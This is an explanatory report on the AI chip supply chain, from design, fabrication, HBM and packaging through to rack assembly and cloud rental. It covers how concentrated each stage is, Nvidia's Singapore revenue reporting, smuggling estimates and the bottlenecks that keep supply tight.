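# How a freeze on export approvals spreads through the concentrated supply of AI chips

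## How an AI chip is made, shipped and rented

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which does many simple calculations at once. Compute is the processing power developers get from these chips, and a developer short of it trains smaller models, trains them more slowly or serves fewer users. No single company makes an AI chip from start to finish. An American firm may design it, a Taiwanese firm may fabricate it and a Korean firm may supply its memory. The finished product may need an export license, which is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination or user, or for a particular use.

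Governments sometimes stop approving chip exports. A freeze in one place might leave a developer on another continent waiting for chips, partly because of where the chips come from and partly because of where they end up, which is often not the developer's country. The Rubin GPU, Nvidia's current data-center chip, began reaching customers in the autumn of 2026, and its route from order to use illustrates both causes.

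### From order to finished chip

Nvidia often sells Rubin chips through server makers, system integrators and distributors, which sell on to the companies that will run the machines. It relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, and they need so much notice that Nvidia makes commitments to them before its own customers have committed to buy. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company builds products and holds stock ahead of expected demand, and it has seen lead times of more than 12 months (the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods). Lead times include time spent in a queue, so they can be far longer than the work itself. Because Nvidia builds ahead of demand, a chip need not have a fixed destination while it is in production, unless it is a version designed for a single market.

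Engineers, most of them at large American companies, first design the chip, using specialized software to work out where billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) will sit and how wires will connect them. The finished design is a set of data files, and sending these to the factory is called "tape-out". Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, aims to complete new data-center chip designs every year, and its work on successive generations overlaps. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names AMD as a competitor, along with Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with data-center operators such as Google.

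The factory, or fab, turns those files into patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon with room for many copies of the same chip. It uses lithography, a process similar to photographic printing, in which a machine projects the pattern of one layer onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch or deposit material where the light has fallen, and the fab repeats the cycle until the circuit is complete. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes in explaining why governments could monitor chip production. The machines work for years, so a Rubin order uses ones already in place, and a delay at ASML holds back new factories long before it affects chips on order.

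Wafer fabrication uses chemicals and the chip's design to turn blank wafers into wafers covered in finished circuits. A saw then cuts each wafer into dies, small rectangles that carry one circuit each. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates Rubin's wafers on what the industry calls a 3-nanometer process. Each Rubin GPU uses two large compute dies with 336 billion transistors between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A wafer this advanced spends months in the fab because it passes through so many steps.

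Public statements about Nvidia's Rubin platform show roughly how long a new chip design takes to reach volume production. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in 2025 that the platform's chips were already "in fab" and that volume production would follow the next year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. The market research firm TrendForce, citing press reports, put the start of volume production at TSMC in early 2026. Test runs and corrections take up much of the time between those dates, and they are not needed for a repeat order of a chip already in production.

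While TSMC works on the processor, other companies make its memory, which also starts as blank wafers and takes months. A processor stands idle if it calculates faster than data arrive, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Each Rubin GPU carries eight stacks of the newest type, HBM4, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a report from the Korean news site iNews24. Together they hold up to 288 gigabytes. Nvidia buys memory from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and from the American company Micron. Samsung announced with its first-quarter results for 2026 that it had begun volume sales of HBM4 for Rubin systems, at about the time TSMC was starting on the processors.

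The processor and memory production lines meet at advanced packaging. For ordinary electronics, packaging means putting a die in a protective case with metal contacts. For an AI chip, it means joining compute dies and HBM stacks on one base to form a single component, with wiring far finer than a circuit board could carry. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, describes it as the step that "binds logic and memory into a working accelerator" (another word for an AI chip). Nvidia uses CoWoS, TSMC's version of the technique, and most of this work happens in Taiwan. Packaging takes weeks rather than months, but it can't begin until both the processors and the memory have arrived. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) concludes that memory and packaging therefore matter as much as the compute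 die itself. A shortage of either leaves working processors unusable.

Manufacturers test dies while they are still on the wafer, because packaging one bad die with eight good memory stacks can waste all of them. They then test the packaged chip, and later the board and the full machine. This stage yields chips that work at their rated speed, plus some rejects. Each round of testing is short compared with fabrication. Nvidia names Hon Hai (the Taiwanese group that trades as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among its contractors for assembling, testing and packaging its final products.

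### From finished chip to working rack

A tested Rubin GPU is of little use on its own. It needs a power supply, cooling, and an ordinary processor, a CPU, to feed it data and instructions. The largest AI models also need more memory than one GPU has, so developers split a model across many GPUs, which repeatedly exchange partial results during the calculation. The GPUs sit idle when the links between them are slow, so Nvidia treats the whole data center, rather than the single machine, as its unit of compute.

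Server makers assemble the chips into servers, which are computers that do work for other computers over a network. The servers go into a rack, a cabinet that also holds their power, cooling and network equipment. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, each board holds two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU, and each tray holds two boards. Eighteen trays and the switches that connect them fill the rack, which is about as big as a large refrigerator. It contains 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 576 stacks of HBM, and its internal links are fast enough for software to treat the 72 GPUs as one very large chip.

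Larger systems combine many racks, and some of these hold no GPUs. Nvidia describes a 40-rack system with 1,152 Rubin GPUs, which fill only 16 NVL72 racks. The other racks include ones for CPUs, storage and networking. A buyer that has received all its GPUs but no network switches cannot run them as one system. Nvidia reports that because some of its products go into complex data-center projects, a shortage of a single component has reduced its revenue by much more than the lost sales of that component.

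This stage involves more firms than the earlier ones, and they are more widely scattered. In a May 2026 press release, Nvidia (2026) listed Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among the builders of Rubin systems, alongside Taiwanese manufacturers such as Asus, Compal, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. It counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries across the supply chain, and 150 partners in Taiwan alone. Nvidia says a tray now takes about five minutes to assemble, down from more than an hour and a half in the previous generation, Blackwell. A full rack needs much more work, including cooling connections and tests under load, but Nvidia says only a month passed between the first production rack and delivery to a customer. Nvidia, as the seller, may be understating these times, but they still suggest that most of the waiting happens earlier, in the fabs and in the queue for them, or later, at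 the border and at the site.

The tested rack is then shipped to another country, which takes days by air or weeks by sea if nothing holds it up. This shipment may need an export license. The parts have usually crossed other borders already. For example, memory may have gone from South Korea to Taiwan for packaging, and finished chips from Taiwan to a server factory elsewhere. A delay at this stage ties up a large sum of money, because it strands the processors, memory, packaging work and assembly all at once. Increasing production upstream will not get that rack to its buyer.

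To install delivered racks, technicians connect power, coolant and network cables, load the software and test the system. A large AI data center can draw hundreds of megawatts, and Nvidia estimates that roughly 30 percent of this power goes on conversion, distribution and cooling before it reaches the GPUs. Rubin racks also need plumbing because they are cooled by liquid rather than air. Nvidia now sells ready-made data-center modules to shorten the work, and *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) reports the company's estimate that they cut deployment from months to weeks. In December 2026 Nvidia and Foxconn announced a container holding seven racks, which they expect to cut installation from about six months to as little as 14 days.

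The 14 days apply only if the site is ready, and it may well not be. Nvidia tells its investors that expanding the energy supply takes several years. A buyer who has racks but no power connection can't use them, and may be no better off than a buyer whose racks are still in the factory.

The whole sequence was complete for the first Rubin customers by mid-November 2026, more than half a year after volume production began at TSMC. According to the summary of Nvidia's quarterly results in 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius had working racks. All five are cloud providers, which own servers and rent out their computing power.

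### Buying compute and renting it

One way for a developer to get compute is to buy servers. It has to order them from a server maker such as Asus or Dell, find a building with enough power and cooling, and employ people to keep them running. It then decides what runs on the servers and when, for as long as the hardware lasts. The price is high because AI chips are the most costly item in an AI data center, and the developer pays it before the first training run. The developer also has to wait through every step, from the queue for chips to the power connection.

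A customer can also rent AI chips from a cloud provider. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest providers worldwide. Oracle supplies large AI clusters, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius also offer Nvidia's newest machines. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent handle much of the renting in China and, to some extent, elsewhere in Asia. If the provider has machines free, a customer can start work almost at once. Many AI developers build and run their models on rented Nvidia hardware.

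A rented chip stays in the provider's data center. The developer sends its program and data there over the internet, and the GPUs do the calculations and send back the results. These may be a few lines of text from a chatbot or, after a training run, the model's weights, the long list of numbers set by training. Because only data cross the border, a laboratory in Brazil can train a model on GPUs in Malaysia without any chips entering Brazil. Distance adds a fraction of a second to each exchange, which hardly matters for a training run of several weeks.

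A customer who rents chips has to trust the provider's machines with its model and data. Nvidia's Rubin racks keep each customer's work separate and encrypt data as it moves between chips, so that the provider can't read it either. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and Nebius are among the clouds adopting this protection. It makes renting practical for companies that would otherwise insist on owning their hardware, but they still depend on the provider having capacity and accepting them as customers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* concludes that cloud access can itself be a bottleneck, whoever owns the chips. A bottleneck here is a stage with few or no substitutes, so stopping it stops much of what flows through the chain.

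Customers who rent computing power are also exposed to delays in the supply of new hardware, because cloud providers depend on the same fabs, memory makers and server factories as everyone else. A provider whose order is late has less to rent out. Even Nvidia rents computing power from cloud companies for its own research, under contracts of several years, and it reports that changes in the timing and availability of those services have affected its development schedule.

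A developer's supply can therefore depend on export approvals for another country. Suppose the Brazilian laboratory has reserved time on racks that its provider is about to install in Malaysia, and approvals for shipments to Malaysia stop while the racks are still at a factory in Taiwan. The laboratory then has to wait until the racks can ship, even if nobody has restricted shipments to Brazil.

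## How concentrated each stage is, and how that is measured

A laboratory whose racks cannot ship will look for another supplier. Its chances of finding one depend on concentration, the share of a stage's output that the largest firms, countries or legal jurisdictions hold. The laboratory has no alternative if one company makes everything at a stage, but if fifty companies share the output, it can probably find one that the freeze hasn't affected, unless all fifty depend on the same supplier or government.

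### Firms, countries and jurisdictions

Counting by country is harder than counting by firm, because a product can be assigned to the country where its maker has its head office or to the country where the factory stands. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, counted the two separately for 47 countries and territories, using a list of 137 inputs and services that AI systems need. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of these, but operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnamese companies supply one, while operations in Vietnam account for four, including chip assembly and testing. These figures count activities, not output, so they aren't market shares. Liu and Turobov also warn that neither a head office nor a factory proves that the local government controls the activity.

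Concentration by legal jurisdiction is the share of a stage's output that a particular government can lawfully stop. Often this is the government of the country where the company has its head office or factory, but US export law also applies to many goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. The lithography company ASML is Dutch and needs Dutch export licenses, but a bill in the US Congress would cut it off from its Chinese customers and give allied governments 150 days to comply, according to International Business Times' *A Dutch Chipmaker's Balancing Act Between Washington And Beijing* (2026). When two governments can each stop the same machine, the jurisdictions' shares add up to more than 100 percent.

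### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often reduce a list of market shares to one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Concentration can be scored by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Two firms with shares of 90 and 10 percent give 8,100 + 100 = 8,200. Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, the maximum, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies classed any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They chose that threshold to judge whether a merger might raise prices, so it is only a loose guide to how exposed a supply chain is.

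Chip companies rarely publish exact shares, but partial data can still give a minimum value for the index. The index is at least the square of the largest share, so a market in which one firm holds 66 percent scores at least 4,356 however the others divide the rest. It is also at least 10,000 divided by the number of firms, which is the score when all firms are the same size.

The result depends on how one groups the producers. Suppose that, in the example with three firms, those with 50 and 20 percent have their head offices in the same country. The shares by home country are then 70 and 30 percent, and the index rises from 3,800 to 5,800. Grouping firms by home country can never lower the index, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. Grouping by factory location can lower it, since one firm may have plants in several countries. The index doesn't work properly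 for legal jurisdictions, because their shares overlap. A more useful measure there is the percentage of the stage that a single government can stop. In this example it could be 100 percent, although no firm holds more than half.

### From lithography machines to cloud companies

ASML makes all EUV machines, and the next stage, fabrication, is almost as concentrated. TSMC fabricates almost all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026). The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain. They made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, so TSMC's share by number may have been as high as 94 percent. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, but it is investing heavily in Arizona and also in Japan and Germany. As those plants take on more of the work, fabrication will become less concentrated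 by territory but no less concentrated by firm.

How concentrated packaging appears depends on how the market is defined. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, but CoWoS is TSMC's own technique, so this is nearly true by definition. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, looked at the packaging of all data-center AI chips, including networking chips and the CPUs in AI servers. It put Taiwanese companies' share in 2024 at about 77 percent, or 90 percent without HBM assembly, most of which takes place in South Korea. DIGITIMES expects Taiwan's share to stay near 70 percent until 2030 despite new competition from Intel, Samsung and others.

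Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's HBM. Their market shares shift as each qualifies its newest memory with Nvidia, but the concentration index stays high because there are so few firms. Micron, the only American company of the three, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so here too measuring concentration by head office gives a different result from measuring it by factory location.

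In chip design, Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had sold by the end of 2025, and for more than 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Its share of capacity is higher because its chips are faster than average. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of simple 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for the H100, Nvidia's most common chip in 2023 and 2024. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses specifications on paper, and actual performance can differ. The sales estimates are also rough, and for most of them the top of the 90 percent range is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

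Server assembly involves many more companies. Nvidia's list of firms that build Rubin systems includes four large brands and at least five Taiwanese manufacturers. Nine firms with equal shares would score about 1,100. Exact shares are hard to measure because a Taiwanese contractor may build a server that an American company sells under its own name, and an analyst can reasonably credit it to either. Taiwanese firms are prominent whichever way the servers are credited, but some of their factories are outside Taiwan.

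The last stage of the supply chain is ownership of the finished machines. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about 25 percent, equal to about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The same few companies are also Nvidia's largest customers. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates ownership.

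The table turns these shares into index scores. "At least" marks a floor, used where the exact shares are uncertain.

| Stage | Largest known share | Index by firm | Index by home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI chip fabrication, by number of chips, 2025 | TSMC, up to 94% | up to about 8,900 | up to about 8,900 |
| Data-center AI packaging without HBM assembly, 2024 | Taiwanese firms together, 90% | no firm figure | at least 8,100 |
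| High-bandwidth memory | three firms, nearly all | at least about 3,300 | at least about 5,000 |
| AI chip design, by computing capacity, end of 2025 | Nvidia, over 66% | at least 4,350 | about 8,900 (by number of chips, 2025) |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | at least 1,150 | at least 5,000 |

The scores by firm and by country differ most in the last two rows. Of the five chip designers that Epoch AI tracks, all but Huawei are American, so design is moderately divided among firms but hardly divided among countries. Ownership of compute has the lowest score by firm of any stage in the table, and it falls below the antitrust agencies' threshold if the remaining 29 percent is widely spread. Its score by home country is above 5,000 because all five hyperscalers are American. A developer in a dispute with one cloud company can switch to another, but most of the alternatives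 are subject to the same government.

### Where the compute is

Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so researchers can use customs records to trace which countries they go to from there. Using these records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI found that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI first published these results, listed in *Geopolitics of AI*, in October 2026. The American share is still rising, and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is about 18 percent when measured by number of chips instead of computing power, because Chinese buyers rely more on slower models.

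An older method is to list the large machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of known AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, while Britain, Germany and Japan, all strong in traditional supercomputing, had become marginal. The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and coverage varied by company. Chinese machines are especially hard to verify. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers up to July 2025, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned expansion.

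The two methods give similar shares for the United States but differ on China, at 10 percent and 15 percent. Epoch AI's ownership data put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but exclude smuggled chips and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. The smuggled chips could explain much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

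Customs records have a related weakness because two countries may record the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) concludes that the gap fits a pattern of smuggling. About $3 billion of servers could be counted in either Malaysia or China, depending on which country's records an analyst trusts.

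Data on who owns AI chips and where they are located do not show who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud companies, so the chips they use are listed under owners such as Microsoft and Amazon. Google also rents out part of its 25 percent. The leading AI laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI compute in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). For a laboratory that rents, concentration among the clouds that will accept it as a customer matters more than the world total. That group may be much smaller, and no public dataset measures it.

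### Rival chips from the same factories

Google and Amazon both design their own AI chips and produce them on a large scale. Google's stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 was equivalent to almost 4 million H100s. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, roughly 65 percent more than in the second. The total computing power of these shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because more of the chips were powerful newer models, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Amazon had deployed more than a million of its Trainium chips by December 2025, and about half a million were already running for Anthropic at one site in Indiana, as Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports. These chips reduce Nvidia's share, which lowers the concentration index for chip design.

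Alternatives to Nvidia's chips do much less to spread the risk further up the chain, because they need the same inputs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value. If TSMC's packaging lines are full, a larger order for TPUs can mean fewer Nvidia GPUs. An accident at those lines would delay all four designers at once. A second design protects buyers against problems specific to Nvidia, such as a faulty chip or a company decision to stop deliveries. It helps less against a freeze on export approvals, because US rules generally define controlled chips by performance rather than brand.

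Google's and Amazon's chips are also harder to buy. Both companies have used most of them in their own data centers, where outsiders can rent them, and Google began selling TPUs to customers such as Anthropic only in 2026. A developer that wants to own its hardware might therefore leave these chips out of the calculation, while one that is content to rent could include them. Removing Google's TPUs alone, which made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, raises Nvidia's share from 66 percent to about 82 percent and the floor of the index from around 4,350 to more than 6,700.

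### Sales billed in Singapore

Nvidia used to break down its revenue by billing address. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Singapore was its second-largest market by this measure, with 18 percent of revenue, or nearly $23.7 billion, behind the United States with 47 percent. Singapore's share was 22 percent in the quarter to July 2025. *Nvidia's Singapore ties and chip order outlook* (2026), a Straits Times article that ChinaTechNews republished, reports these figures. Billing addresses don't show where chips run, so the figures don't mean that Singapore held about a fifth of Nvidia's output.

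Nvidia stated in its July 2025 filing that nearly all the products it billed through Singapore went elsewhere, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). Import records are consistent with this. Megaspeed, which Bloomberg and The New York Times identified as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, brought in $4.6 billion worth of it from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Nvidia billed more than twice that amount to Singapore in a single quarter.

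From its next filing, for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia grouped customers by headquarters and dropped the separate line for Singapore. The reported share of revenue from customers outside the United States fell from 50 percent to 31 percent. Some of that drop may be a real change in sales, but most of it probably comes from the new definition. A concentration index of Nvidia's markets by country would therefore have risen from at least 2,500 to at least about 4,760, even if the hardware had gone to the same places as before.

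The headquarters figures don't show where chips run either. If an American cloud company installs racks in Malaysia, the sale counts as American. Nvidia noted in the filing that shipping destinations and end customers may differ from headquarters. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that the company had made the change to help shareholders understand where its chips were going. John Reed Stark, a former Securities and Exchange Commission lawyer, objected that headquarters can't establish that, and Nvidia's filing supports him on this. Stark also said that the rules allow companies to classify revenue by headquarters. An audit expert told Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, that the timing was "curious", but that isn't evidence that Nvidia meant to hide anything.

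A much larger figure has circulated since November 2026. Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 percent from 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026). The figure appears to come from a Financial Times report, which Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026) summarizes. The summary calls it "external revenue", which normally means sales to buyers outside the company's group.

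Nvidia's geographic figures can't confirm the $104 billion, because they sort sales by customer and not by the Nvidia subsidiary that booked them, but they do allow a rough comparison. Growth of 72 percent implies that the subsidiary's revenue was about $60 billion the year before, while four quarters at the July 2025 level would total only about $41 billion in Singapore billings. Whichever twelve months "2025" refers to, the subsidiary's revenue was more than twice what Nvidia reported as billed to customers in Singapore. The subsidiary probably also sells to customers with billing addresses in other countries. If so, the $104 billion measures how much of Nvidia's business goes through a company under Singapore's legal jurisdiction, and is a poor measure of the chips physically in Singapore.

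Shipping records would be more useful than either kind of revenue figure. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked for a full account of Nvidia's revenue from Southeast Asia and of the chips it had sold or shipped there. IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Huang agreed to provide it. But shipping records would show only the chips' first destination, and a buyer can move a server after it arrives.

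### What a high score means

A high index means buyers have few substitutes. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, no other company could supply them, and if TSMC stopped packaging AI chips, its rivals could replace only a small part of the work. This gives the dominant firm, and any government that can direct it, considerable power over everyone further down the chain.

Concentration does not show which stage is scarcest, since a monopolist can have plenty of spare capacity. TSMC dominates both advanced fabrication and advanced packaging, yet the four large designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the packaging in 2025 and only about 12 percent of the advanced processor dies. Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year. It describes HBM as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, although three companies make HBM and only one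 makes EUV machines.

The index also doesn't show how long a stoppage will last, which depends mostly on the cause. A government can lift a freeze on approvals with a single decision, while a company that loses a fab to an earthquake may need years to replace it, even though market shares could be identical in both cases.

A low concentration index can also understate the risk when supposedly independent firms rely on one supplier. Dell and Supermicro compete, so a customer who can't get servers from one would normally turn to the other. But in November 2026 both told customers in four Southeast Asian countries that they could not ship certain servers, because Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to hold them.

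## Why supply is tight and slow to expand

A buyer whose usual supplier can't deliver needs another supplier with something left to sell. Tightness is how little spare capacity a stage of the supply chain has compared with demand. It shows in lead times, backlogs (orders accepted but not yet filled) and prices. The AI chip supply chain is both tight and concentrated, but an industry can be one without the other.

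Concentrated supply is not necessarily tight. Suppose one factory makes the world's entire supply of a part and can produce 1,000 units a month but has orders for only 600. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is 10,000, its maximum, yet new customers get their parts promptly, and the factory could lose a third of its machines without missing an order. The components that regulate power inside AI servers are nearly the opposite case. Many companies make them, and the chips among them use manufacturing processes more than 20 years old. Even so, *AI server VRM shifts drive power shortages* (Liu, 2026) reported lead times of more than six months, which industry insiders blamed on low stocks, a surge in AI orders and a shift away from Chinese suppliers.

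### The bottleneck formula

An AI chip needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one limits output. For a chip with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, such as Nvidia's Rubin, the formula is:

N = min(D / 2, M / 8, P, S)

In a given month, D good processor dies and M HBM stacks are available, packaging lines can assemble P chips, and server makers can build S chips into machines. N, the number of chips that reach customers in finished servers, is the smallest number of chips that any of these four limits allows. The following round numbers are invented.

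| Input | Monthly supply | Chips it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Good processor dies (two per chip) | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM stacks (eight per chip) | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| Packaging slots | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Server assembly | 150,000 | 150,000 |

Packaging limits output to 90,000 chips. If memory makers doubled their output to 1.6 million stacks, enough for 200,000 chips, customers would still get 90,000. If packaging lines expanded by a third, to 120,000 slots, output would rise only to 100,000 because memory would then be the limit. Using the remaining 20,000 slots would take another 160,000 stacks. Server makers could lose two-fifths of their capacity before customers received fewer chips.

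Stocks of parts can lift output above the formula's result for a while. Designers can also use fewer memory dies per GPU. A GPU with eight 12-layer HBM stacks has 96 memory dies, not counting the base die under each stack, and one with eight 8-layer stacks has 64. With the smaller stacks, the same supply of memory dies is enough for 50 percent more GPUs, each with a third less memory unless the individual dies hold more. SK Hynix told analysts in October 2026 that some customers were doing this to build more AI chips from a limited supply, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Press reports named Nvidia as one of those customers.

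### Which input has been scarcest

In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that the shortage was in CoWoS packaging rather than in chips. TSMC set out to double its packaging capacity in 2024, but demand still exceeded it. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that packaging and HBM were also the main limits in 2025. By October 2025 TSMC's wafer fabrication was very tight too, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's results call.

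Limited electric power was a competing explanation for the shortage of usable compute. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said he had asked cloud companies about power. They told him that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". These customers wanted TSMC to build more, so they had a reason to play down other obstacles.

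Wei gave stronger evidence about packaging in July 2026. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed Intel's competing technology. Companies rarely welcome a competitor, but TSMC earns most of its revenue from wafers and can sell more of them if someone else packages the dies. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's two most advanced processes and CoWoS were all still short in September.

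Memory was probably the binding constraint on AI chip output by late 2026. SK Hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Requests are an unreliable measure of demand, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more. The switch to shorter memory stacks is better evidence. It gives up performance to save memory dies but saves no packaging slots, so it would make little sense if packaging alone were limiting output. Shorter stacks are also cheaper and easier to make, which may be part of the reason for the switch.

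Memory companies' profits also reflect the shortage. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328 percent higher than a year earlier, and its operating margin reached 80 percent, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Factories can't quadruple their output in a year, so most of that growth must have come from higher prices. Rising prices also raised Micron's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) to 87 percent in the quarter that ended in early September, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Micron had forecast 81 percent for the previous quarter, S&P Global (2026) noted. These figures cover all the memory the companies sell. HBM was less profitable for Micron than ordinary memory, although the gap was closing.

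Prices are a weaker sign of tight supply at TSMC. Its gross margin was about 68 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Wei joked that he was jealous of the memory makers. He also said that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. TSMC therefore rations much of its capacity by queue, so a buyer willing to pay more may still have to wait.

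Server makers have had trouble getting parts. In July 2026, Inventec, which makes server motherboards, warned that gaps in the supply of memory and CPUs would keep widening and could reduce shipments (Lee, 2026, *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26*). Assembly capacity was also under pressure. The president of Wiwynn, a server maker expanding in the Americas and Asia, said that even rapid expansion felt too slow (Lee, 2026, *Wiwynn sees no AI bubble for 4 years as capex surges*).

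Power limits how many delivered chips can run. If each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt site can run at most 50,000. *SuperAI 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that an AMD strategy executive warned in June 2026 that demand was outrunning power generation as well as chip manufacturing. But TSMC sent teams to check construction and power at American data centers and was satisfied with what they found, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, which covers the October results call. SK Hynix's finance chief estimated that cloud companies had more than doubled their secured power in a year. Power seems to have delayed particular sites more than it limited total chip sales.

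### Why output responds slowly

Building a chip factory takes two to three years, and reaching full output takes another one or two, as Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Going from developing a manufacturing process to producing chips in volume takes more than five years. If TSMC had approved a factory when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the factory might not have reached full output until 2026 or 2027.

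The factory also has to wait for machines. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that makers of packaging equipment quoted lead times of at least seven to nine months in July 2026. Those lead times are short compared with a fab's, which is one reason packaging can expand faster. The title's figure of 200,000 wafers a month is market talk, not a TSMC forecast. Machines that test chips have also been in short supply because newer products need more testing, and TSMC has had to divert money to buy more of these machines.

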